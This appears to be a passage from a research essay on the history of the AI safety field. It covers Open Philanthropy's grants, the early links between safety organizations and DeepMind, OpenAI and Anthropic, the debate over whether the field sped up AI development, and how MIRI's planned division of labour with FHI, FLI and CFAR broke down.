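Open Philanthropy's review of its 2015 grant is a good model of how to divide the credit. Of the 37 projects, Open Philanthropy counted about eight that its money might have added and four that Amodei's advocacy had probably saved, and it acknowledged that some of the eight might have gone ahead anyway. It did not claim credit for the 43 peer-reviewed papers that the Future of Life Institute reported from the projects. No comparable estimate seems to exist for the whole programme. Open Philanthropy probably made the field grow earlier and larger than it otherwise would have, though it deserves more credit for the growth before 2022, when there were few other sources of money, than for the growth after that.

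### The trouble with one large funder

A field that depends on one grantmaker may come to share its opinions. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", a phrase they take from Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. They trace this partly to the influence of MIRI and LessWrong. They also describe the field as led by an elite with close ties to major donors, unlike the climate movement, which presented climate change to the public early on as a social problem.

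In 2016 Karnofsky himself listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, because his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. The early record gives this worry some support. Amodei discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky in 2013, helped him estimate when transformative AI might arrive, sat on the Future of Life Institute's panel and reviewed MIRI's papers. Steinhardt had three of these roles and also ran a workshop funded by the institute's competition. A few friends therefore influenced the forecast, the choice of projects and the verdict on a leading rival approach, though none of this was improper.

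The defence is that Open Philanthropy had very few people to ask. It sought out sceptics, paid academics from outside its circle to review MIRI's work, and published many of their reviews. It also gave $14.76 million to an organization whose main ideas its advisers doubted, which a funder that wanted everyone to agree would not have done. This defence works well for technical research, but less well for the assumption that catastrophe deserves more attention than the harm AI is already doing, because Open Philanthropy chose its grantees for sharing that assumption.

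Critics have objected more sharply to Open Philanthropy's political funding. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that it was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid for AI specialists to work in Congress and federal agencies. Some people *Politico* interviewed feared that these fellows would steer lawmakers towards speculative dangers and rules that suited the largest companies. Horizon replied that it did not exist to promote particular policies. Even if the fellows were entirely independent, Open Philanthropy had helped decide what kind of expertise was readily available to Congress. But a government with few technical staff may still be better off with such help than without it.

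Depending on a single donor is also risky in practice, because the donor can change direction. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of smaller causes that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. It planned to keep increasing its grants in its existing fields, including AI safety. But the decision reminded other grantees that a project could lose its main funder without having done anything wrong. One commenter defended Moskovitz by saying that, as far as they knew, he gave more than anyone else to the causes the commenter cared about.

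That is a good reason to be grateful to Moskovitz, but it does not make the grantees safer. Most critics of the funder's dominance want other donors to give more and to choose grants with different advisers. They are not asking the funder to give less.

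## How did early safety organizations come to help the companies building AGI?

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant before 2019 went to OpenAI, a laboratory trying to build AGI. By then, the Singularity Institute had helped DeepMind's founders find their first investor, and warnings about superintelligence had helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start it. None of the early safety organizations had published a plan to help other people build AGI.

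### An introduction to Peter Thiel

DeepMind's connection to the Singularity Institute began with Shane Legg, who first came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. In 2010 Legg and his co-founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, needed money for their new company in London. According to millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel was the institute's lead donor and also paid for the Summit.

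Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, Business Insider reports. At a party at Thiel's home, he talked about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He said that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. Campos and Schiff describe him as the first investor in the first company whose stated mission was to develop AGI.

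The introduction is well documented, but its importance is harder to judge. Few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, and an ordinary one might well have turned Hassabis down. *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's book, says that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because hardly anyone else would have, and that he stopped in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and mainstream. But Hassabis had prepared for a year, and without the introduction he would probably have found some other way to reach Thiel.

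DeepMind's other backers included Elon Musk, Horizons Ventures, the entrepreneur Scott Banister and Jaan Tallinn, who was also a major MIRI donor, according to LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organizations. But later investors are weak evidence that someone else would have funded DeepMind at the start. Tallinn has pointed out that he missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company (*DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*). By 2014 DeepMind was so short of money that it sold itself to Google. The introduction therefore probably brought DeepMind's start forward, perhaps by a year or two, but had little effect on its resources after the sale.

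The Institute's plans did not call for this. Its leaders wanted the Summit to bring people and money to the Institute, but in this case it led a donor to fund an AGI company. Yudkowsky presumably meant to be helpful, but one introduction is not enough to count as a strategy in Mintzberg and Waters's sense. It is part of an emergent pattern only because people who worried about AI later helped start two more companies.

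### From *Superintelligence* to OpenAI

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). The next year Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*.

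On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and proposed five people to govern the technology, including Musk, Bill Gates and Dustin Moskovitz. By November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's replies to it.

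Altman concluded, much as Yudkowsky had in MIRI's early years, that careless people would build AGI unless careful people built it first. Bostrom and MIRI had done more than anyone to spread the premise that AGI would be dangerous, but the emails never name *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky. A commenter on the collection says that Musk and Altman had both read the book and had both met Bostrom in 2015. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes Altman calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. It is therefore well supported that safety arguments in general had an influence, but less certain how much any one author did.

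Fear of Google mattered at least as much. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, one mind would rule the world. Testifying at the trial in 2026, he traced OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He said Page told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for objecting (Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). The Singularity Summit may have helped start DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders feared.

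When Musk gave this testimony, he was trying to win a lawsuit and had his own AI company. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before they fell out. They show that the founders discussed safety privately from the start, so it was more than a public slogan. They also show that it was useful. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and he listed more work on safety among the ways to keep it.

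The founders also knew some of the arguments against their plan. In January 2016 someone whose name the court redacted warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, largely agreed. He thought openness would help an unscrupulous builder if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system were harder to build than an unsafe one. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever said that OpenAI should share less as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

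Bostrom and MIRI meant to convince influential people that superintelligence was dangerous, and they succeeded with Musk and Altman. This influenced the founding of OpenAI, although neither Bostrom nor MIRI had set out to create another AGI developer.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI later betrayed its founding purpose. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages paid to a charitable trust. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026 the jury found he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

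### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was a much more deliberate attempt to influence an AGI developer. It gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. According to the grant notice from Good Ventures, most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI in general. The funder thought general support would probably do some good, but it justified the grant by the partnership, and above all by the chance to "help play a role" in how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

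Karnofsky had close personal ties to the people he was funding. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Good Ventures notice does not mention these ties. The disclosure let readers take the conflict into account, but Open Philanthropy still relied on much the same small circle of advisers.

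The grant soon drew criticism. OpenAI had announced pledges of $1 billion, so $30 million was only 3 percent of its expected funds. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI would not have sold a board seat for so little money unless it was getting something else too. In his view, this was an endorsement as a safety project from Open Philanthropy, whose lead other donors followed. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was sixty times what MIRI had received the year before.

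A commenter replied that pledges are not the same as money received, and later evidence supports this. Musk had promised in 2015 to cover whatever other donors did not, but he gave about $38 million, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly four-fifths as large. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that expanding OpenAI's cluster from 600 to 5,000 GPUs would cost $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for the next year. Another $10 million a year was a lot of money for a laboratory with 55 staff.

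This answers one of Hoffman's objections to the grant but makes another apply. He had told the commenter that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organization that he thought made AI more dangerous.

Someone close to the grant later disputed, in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, that OpenAI had sold the seat. They said that young organizations often give board seats to major backers, and that Altman would have loved Open Philanthropy to join but would not have minded if it declined. This account makes the seat look less like a purchase, but it also suggests that Open Philanthropy had little to bargain with afterwards.

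In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to start a for-profit company. According to a note in the court records written that month by Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis, Altman told her that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had perhaps offered OpenAI a larger sum to stay a non-profit, though he had made no firm commitment. Altman mentioned $100 million. OpenAI did stay a non-profit for the time being, but mainly because its founders could not agree on how much control Musk should have.

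OpenAI started a for-profit arm anyway in March 2019, with Karnofsky on the board. The first investors in this "capped-profit" company could make at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would belong to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. No published document shows that Karnofsky obtained these safeguards, though a safety-minded director would want them. The person close to the grant wrote that it is generally "pretty tough" to show what one director has changed.

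Open Philanthropy made the grant as a deliberate strategy, stating its purpose in advance, and took a board seat. The endorsement that worried Hoffman was at most a side effect. Whether the strategy succeeded depends on what the board could do when it disagreed with the company.

### Anthropic, the board crisis and the restructuring

Amodei and Christiano both attended the dinner where OpenAI's founders first discussed creating it, and each led its safety team for a time. Both also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which helped bring the subject into mainstream computer science. Campos and Schiff group them with Karnofsky as less pessimistic than MIRI. The three expected AI to improve gradually and thought the technical problems could be solved, so it made sense to them to work inside the companies that had the best models.

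Christiano and Amodei both left OpenAI after 2020. Christiano started a research non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Moskovitz also invested. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board the same year. Anthropic's founders wanted a laboratory that took safety more seriously than OpenAI did, much as OpenAI's founders had wanted one that took it more seriously than Google did. Open Philanthropy did not anticipate a third AGI developer in its 2017 case for the grant, so Anthropic was an emergent result for the funder, although it was deliberate for Amodei.

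In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The directors who voted for this included Helen Toner, who worked at the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy had paid to start, and Sutskever, who testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and Sutskever lost their board seats.

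The directors had the legal power that the 2019 structure promised them, and they used it. But they could not hold the company together without Altman, because the staff and the main investor could leave. A seat on that board carried much less power than Open Philanthropy had reason to expect in 2017. The episode is weaker evidence about what Karnofsky achieved while he was a director, when OpenAI was smaller and had less money at stake.

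OpenAI finished converting into a more conventional company in October 2025, with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now a foundation, holds 26 percent of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. In 2019, by contrast, the non-profit had been entitled to all returns above the investors' caps. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to hold to its mission (Inside Philanthropy, 2026).

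In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion (KTVU's *Live updates*). Google DeepMind and Anthropic are its main rivals. Hassabis still runs DeepMind. In June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the laboratories.

### The case that safety organizations sped up the race

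Critics within the field think this history did more harm than good. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Safety organizations and their donors gave AGI developers something they would otherwise have lacked or had to wait for, such as money, staff, a good reputation or the conviction that AGI was possible.
2. This help brought powerful AI systems closer.
3. Each new developer made the others move faster.
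4. Faster progress left less time to learn how to make AI safe.
5. The safety work and influence that the field gained were not worth the time it lost.

The first premise is hard to deny. There is also good evidence for the third, some of it from OpenAI's first day. On December 11, 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or DeepMind would beat it. OpenAI did try to limit the race in its 2018 charter, which promised that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, it has strong reasons to decide that none do.

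People who prefer to study the most capable models available reject the fourth premise. They want to use advanced language models to automate safety research, which requires those models to exist first. MIRI thinks this will fail, so it regards any loss of time as serious.

Defenders concentrate on the second premise, arguing that other people would have built AGI anyway, with fewer colleagues who worried about it. Musk said at the trial that in 2015 Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Sutskever argued in 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. If that is true, chip makers had much more influence on the timing than any charity did. Campos and Schiff report a similar defence of the 2017 grant, that without it OpenAI would have survived by raising money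 a little earlier or from somebody else, and Open Philanthropy would have had no say in what it did.

This reply is convincing about whether companies would have tried to build AGI, but much less convincing about when. A delay of even two or three years would matter a great deal to people who think alignment research is running late. The reply also depends on money being easy to replace and safety-minded people being rare. Both may be true, but those people did not work only on safety. Amodei and Christiano helped develop a way of training AI on human judgements. They regarded this as safety research, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for the general public.

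The reply is stronger for the grant itself than its critics usually allow. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that potential backers had some appetite for donations but a "very large appetite" for investments. Without Open Philanthropy's money, OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner and grown faster, so the grant could have slowed it slightly. The older links are harder to defend this way, because money for AGI was scarce in 2010, and in 2015 OpenAI's founders were acting on a fear that safety writers had helped to spread. If the field accelerated AI, its ideas and introductions probably contributed more than its grants.

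### What evidence would decide it?

Hassabis could say which other investors he had approached in 2010 and how they answered. If several were ready to invest, the introduction to Thiel hardly mattered. OpenAI's accounts for 2017 would show how long it could have continued without the grant and which experiments it would have postponed. Google's internal records from before ChatGPT would be the most useful, because they could show how capable its unreleased systems were and how long it planned to keep them private. If Google was within months of a similar product, OpenAI changed the timing very little.

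The benefits need the same scrutiny. Minutes from Karnofsky's years on the board might show that he changed a decision, for example about safety staff or releasing a model. Researchers could also compare companies whose founders came from the safety field with others that had equally good models. If the first group tested its models no more carefully and released them no more slowly, the defence would be much weaker.

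Even complete records would leave much to judgement, since some of the disagreement is about what company leaders really intend and how they will behave when the danger is greatest. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, acted before this was resolved. It closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme had done good or harm, given its many chances to speed up AI.

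## Did the planned division of labour among the early organizations hold?

By 2014 several organizations were warning about advanced AI, and MIRI thought it could leave some of its work to them. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI and leave most public outreach to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell and a few others, such as James Barrat, who had written a popular book on the danger. MIRI would also finish a few projects in strategy research, the study of how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. FHI would then do most of this research, helped by the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute "if they hire researchers".

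The parts of the plan fitted together. Russell was talking to colleagues at AI conferences, and MIRI had heard that some researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could work on. MIRI was writing a technical agenda to answer them. When recruiting for itself conflicted with building a wider field, MIRI put recruiting first because it believed nobody else offered full-time jobs in Friendly AI research. This belief was roughly true for MIRI's kind of mathematics. But FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, so the roles already overlapped when MIRI wrote the plan.

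### What MIRI kept for itself

MIRI intended to continue some outreach. In his review of 2013, Muehlhauser distinguished direct outreach, which told people about superintelligence, from indirect outreach, which taught them ideas that might make them more willing to listen. Direct outreach had gone poorly. His talks at universities and technology companies drew between 15 and 40 people each, and two events to which MIRI invited several major journalists led to no major press stories.

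Indirect outreach seemed to work better. Yudkowsky was writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction whose hero thinks like a scientist, and MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they first came across MIRI or its friends, the most common answer was the book. Their answers are decent evidence of where MIRI's supporters came from, but they don't show how many readers the book put off. MIRI therefore planned more indirect outreach and less direct outreach for 2014.

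MIRI's move away from direct outreach was also partly due to luck. It would have kept running the Singularity Summit if Singularity University had not offered to buy it.

MIRI cut back on strategy research for a different reason: large projects taught it little. Muehlhauser guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses to produce evidence strong enough to double the odds on one important question. Interviewing an expert took only a few hours, and MIRI and FHI already had a backlog of conclusions that nobody had written up. MIRI preferred to explain those and to describe open questions for students. Its staff had also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so they knew FHI's work well and had good reason to expect it to continue.

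### The institute at Oxford

In October 2005, FHI wrote on its first website that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". The technology writer James Martin paid for the first three years. Bostrom told Asterisk for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that he was looking for "brainpower especially", and for people willing to work on subjects that had no clear method yet.

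Sandberg (2024), an insider, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI began mostly with the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory. A European Union grant paid for much of this work, and researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics only for the funding. AI became a main subject almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about all the risks to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI's turn to AI was therefore emergent at first, although its leaders soon adopted it and hired for it.

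FHI then did much of the strategy research that MIRI had left to it, largely as MIRI had predicted in its plan. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers and found that a winner-takes-all contest could push them to neglect safety. Other FHI researchers surveyed experts on when human-level AI might arrive, and studied China's AI industry and the ways criminals or governments might misuse AI. In 2017 Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance, which became FHI's largest team. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

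But FHI never worked only on strategy. Its researchers also studied how an AI could learn people's values by watching what they do, and how to build systems that let people interrupt them. They published at AI conferences partly because many practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

Under its own plan for dividing labour, FHI looked for neglected subjects, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and hoped to hand them to others once they were established. Its governance team left in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, now one of the leading organizations in its field. This was only partly the kind of handover FHI had planned, because the team left to escape restrictions that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had imposed.

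### How Oxford closed it

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI left a large part of it unspent. The faculty had little capacity to process new appointments, and in 2020 it froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Researchers left as their contracts ended. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

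Sandberg calls these years a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and recalls that it took 308 emails to move one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. He also accepts some of the blame, saying that FHI neglected university politics, several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one. Sandberg warns that his account is not unbiased, and it does not give the faculty's reasons. The closure still fits Mintzberg and Waters's imposed strategy quite well, because a more powerful body forced it on an institute that had money and wanted to continue.

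MIRI had seen university affiliation as FHI's advantage, but it also allowed Oxford's philosophy faculty to shut FHI down, whereas MIRI had no parent institution that could close it.

The Cambridge centre, founded in 2012, was the organization closest to FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped create it and became its first executive director. It shared FHI's core interest in existential risk, and its researcher Shahar Avin led the session at FHI that designed *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players work through possible AI futures. In 2015 it helped fund the Future of Life Institute's first big conference.

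### From a private conference to television voters

The Future of Life Institute began in May 2014 with the very broad mission to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life" and develop optimistic visions of the future, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's five founders, had already helped found CSER.

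The Future of Life Institute deliberately kept its early outreach quiet. It barred journalists from its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and asked participants not to share anyone's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders and Russell on the organizing committee. Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", and Yudkowsky sat on its panel. The institute then ran the grant competition that Open Philanthropy co-funded, in which FHI's researchers won $1.8 million. MIRI had not planned for one of the outreach groups to also fund technical research.

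The Future of Life Institute gradually turned to larger audiences. Its *Our history* lists the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a set of guidelines for AI that California's legislature endorsed the next year, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons that has had over 100 million views. The institute also campaigned for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2022 its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, testified to the European Parliament about regulating general-purpose AI.

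On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to meet that standard in six months, so a company that took the letter literally would have had to stop for much longer.

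More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but Silicon Valley "did not heed" its call for a pause, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) put it. The letter did help get politicians and journalists to discuss a pause, though ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made them much more interested in AI.

The institute asked for more on October 22, 2025, when it released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signers as different as Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Instead of a minimum period like the 2023 letter's, the statement sets conditions for ending the ban, which brings it close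 to the halt MIRI wants. By August 2026 the statement had more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the letter.

The institute published a poll with the statement, in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark went further than the poll when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because someone can want rules for AI and still want their own country to build superintelligence first.

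In February 2026 the institute launched a campaign that could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. According to Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026), the advertisements praise human hands and honest work, and the announcement discusses jobs and children. The institute now has more than 35 full-time staff. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of "doomerism" that would help China win the AI race.

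Of all the organizations in the 2014 plan, the Future of Life Institute has stayed closest to the role MIRI expected of it. Comparing its work with its own founding mission is less informative, because the mission was so broad that almost any work would have fitted it.

### Rationality training leaves MIRI and comes back

MIRI had already handed over one kind of indirect outreach, teaching reasoning, to a separate non-profit. MIRI's supporters began holding short reasoning courses, called minicamps, in 2011, and filed papers for the non-profit that July. It was legally called the Feynman Foundation until July 2012, when it became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as CFAR's founders.

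CFAR ran workshops to teach reasoning, as planned, but it did not stay separate from AI safety for long. In December 2016 it announced that AI safety would be its new focus. It wanted participants including effective altruists choosing careers and "rationality geeks" who would study how thinking works, "even in domains as confusing as AI safety" (*CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*). Some supporters had valued its neutrality between causes. CFAR also helped run MIRI's later workshops for computer scientists. The two organizations were again using rationality training to find researchers about five years after MIRI had spun it off.

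CFAR then did little publicly for about five years. When it returned in September 2025, it asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to look like the one official place for the subject (*CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*). It ran two workshops that winter, and *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* announced another for the autumn of 2026. By then it was again offering general rationality training on a small scale.

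### Where the roles crossed

MIRI kept to its planned role for most of a decade. In October 2016 it still described itself as a non-profit doing basic research on technical questions (MIRI 2016). That year Russell, whom MIRI had listed under outreach, opened a technical research centre at Berkeley.

By the time of the pause letter, the division had largely broken down. The Future of Life Institute listed Soares of MIRI, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin of the Cambridge centre, Russell, Tallinn and Critch among the prominent signers. Yudkowsky published his own, much more drastic demand a week later, and MIRI soon made public communication one of its main activities. In the year FHI closed, MIRI also returned to strategy research through its new technical governance team, having previously left such work largely to FHI.

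Some of this overlap was wasteful, and it gave the public competing demands for a six-month pause and an indefinite halt. But a strict division would have been fragile. Strategy research kept going because FHI was not the only organization doing it. If it had been, a dispute with one university faculty could have ended most of that work.

### Work that nobody had assigned

The 2014 plan gave AI companies no part in safety research. MIRI considered asking companies for sponsorship but was not optimistic, because its work had "little near-term commercial relevance". That judgement was sound for MIRI's mathematics, but it did not apply to research on making language models do what users ask, because companies could sell the results.

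Companies also had the most capable models, far more computing power and higher salaries, so technical safety research increasingly moved to them. Jan Leike, who worked on technical safety at FHI in 2016, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Victoria Krakovna helped found the Future of Life Institute and became a research scientist at DeepMind. MIRI's belief that it was the only employer for this kind of researcher was out of date within a few years.

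Governments followed, with Britain setting up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the United States creating one inside its standards agency soon afterwards. Campos and Schiff cite the American institute as evidence that policymakers were now using ideas MIRI and FHI had promoted. Paul Christiano, who had been a regular at MIRI's workshops in 2014, became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, the month FHI closed. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes could negotiate on behalf of a state for early access to companies' new models, which no charity in MIRI's plan could have done.

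### Why nobody could enforce it

Mintzberg and Waters considered a strategy fully deliberate only if the people carrying it out shared the intention and outside forces did not interfere. A plan for a whole field could hardly meet either condition. MIRI wrote that it was "leaving" work to other organizations, but did not say that any of them had agreed to take it on. People from MIRI and FHI met in Oxford in December 2012 to discuss future plans, and Tallinn gave money or time to several of the groups, but none of this gave MIRI authority over the other groups' staff.

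Those with power over these organizations had aims other than maintaining the planned division of labour. Oxford's philosophy faculty controlled FHI's appointments. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, FHI and CFAR and could have tied its grants to fixed roles but did not. Companies could hire researchers away from any of these organizations.

The division lasted as long as it did because it suited each organization. Sandberg writes that FHI tried to work where its extra effort would do the most good, and MIRI reasoned similarly when it left outreach to others. Organizations that reason this way tend to take on different tasks without any agreement, because each can add less to a task that others already do well. They will also abandon their roles together if circumstances change. In 2023 the public suddenly became willing to listen, so more outreach looked worthwhile to nearly all the organizations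 at once.

MIRI's retreat from outreach was therefore a deliberate strategy, but its expectations of the other organizations were closer to a forecast. The pattern across the field was emergent and most resembles Mintzberg and Waters's consensus type, in which people converge without direction from above. MIRI had committed to its retreat only for the rest of 2014, so it broke no promise when it resumed public outreach nine years later.

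## Was this strategic learning, outside pressure or hindsight?

MIRI's campaign, the field's help to AI companies and the division of labour among the early organizations all look at least partly emergent. Calling them emergent assumes that the leaders meant what they wrote in their plans, that their later actions form a pattern, that nobody had intended that pattern, and that the leaders changed course because they had learned something rather than because events forced them to. Mintzberg and Waters's definition does not strictly require the last assumption, but they associated emergent strategy with learning, and leaders usually claim to have learned something when they explain a change of course.

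### Did the leaders mean what they wrote?

Mintzberg and Waters warned that intentions are hard to identify, especially those of an organization rather than one person. Vaguely stated goals make this harder. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon wrote that MIRI's goal throughout its history had been to ensure "that the long-term future goes well". MIRI's leaders could have said the same while speeding up AGI, proving theorems or briefing senators, so nothing they did could show that they had departed from that goal.

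Appeals for money can be vaguer still. In a public discussion, someone asked MIRI for a list of its recent results and what they had cost. Duncan Sabien, who works there, answered that MIRI wanted donors who would pay for a variety of experiments, many of which would fail. Sabien added that donors who wanted a specific product should give MIRI less. The answer is candid and suits an organization that expects to change direction, but it commits MIRI to almost nothing.

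The premise is fairly well supported where a plan was specific. MIRI said it would hire about ten researchers in two years and nearly did. Open Philanthropy named four kinds of grant and made all four within three years. The premise is much less well supported for MIRI's plan to build an AGI after 2013, because the evidence for that is mainly two words in the bylaws and what people remember.

### How many changes make a pattern?

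MIRI says it has changed its main focus six times since 2000, about once every four years. A sceptic could say these changes are a series of fresh starts with no pattern.

MIRI's broadest goal has hardly changed since about 2003, but the same is true of most charities. Its daily work has changed almost completely. A more useful measure of strategy is what took up most of the staff's time for several years in a row. By that measure, MIRI had four successive strategies: community-building, mathematics, engineering and the campaign for a halt. In 2021 and 2022, its leaders were looking for a plan and it had no strategy. The series of changes was not itself a strategy. Sabien called MIRI nearly a ship of Theseus, after the puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced, because different people had championed its various projects.

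The premise is weakest for the field's help to AI companies. Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel, the warnings that influenced OpenAI's founders and the creation of Anthropic involved mostly different people and spanned more than ten years. They look like a pattern largely because all three companies now lead the industry. If DeepMind had gone bankrupt in 2012, few people would remember how its founders met its first investor.

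### Honda's missing plan

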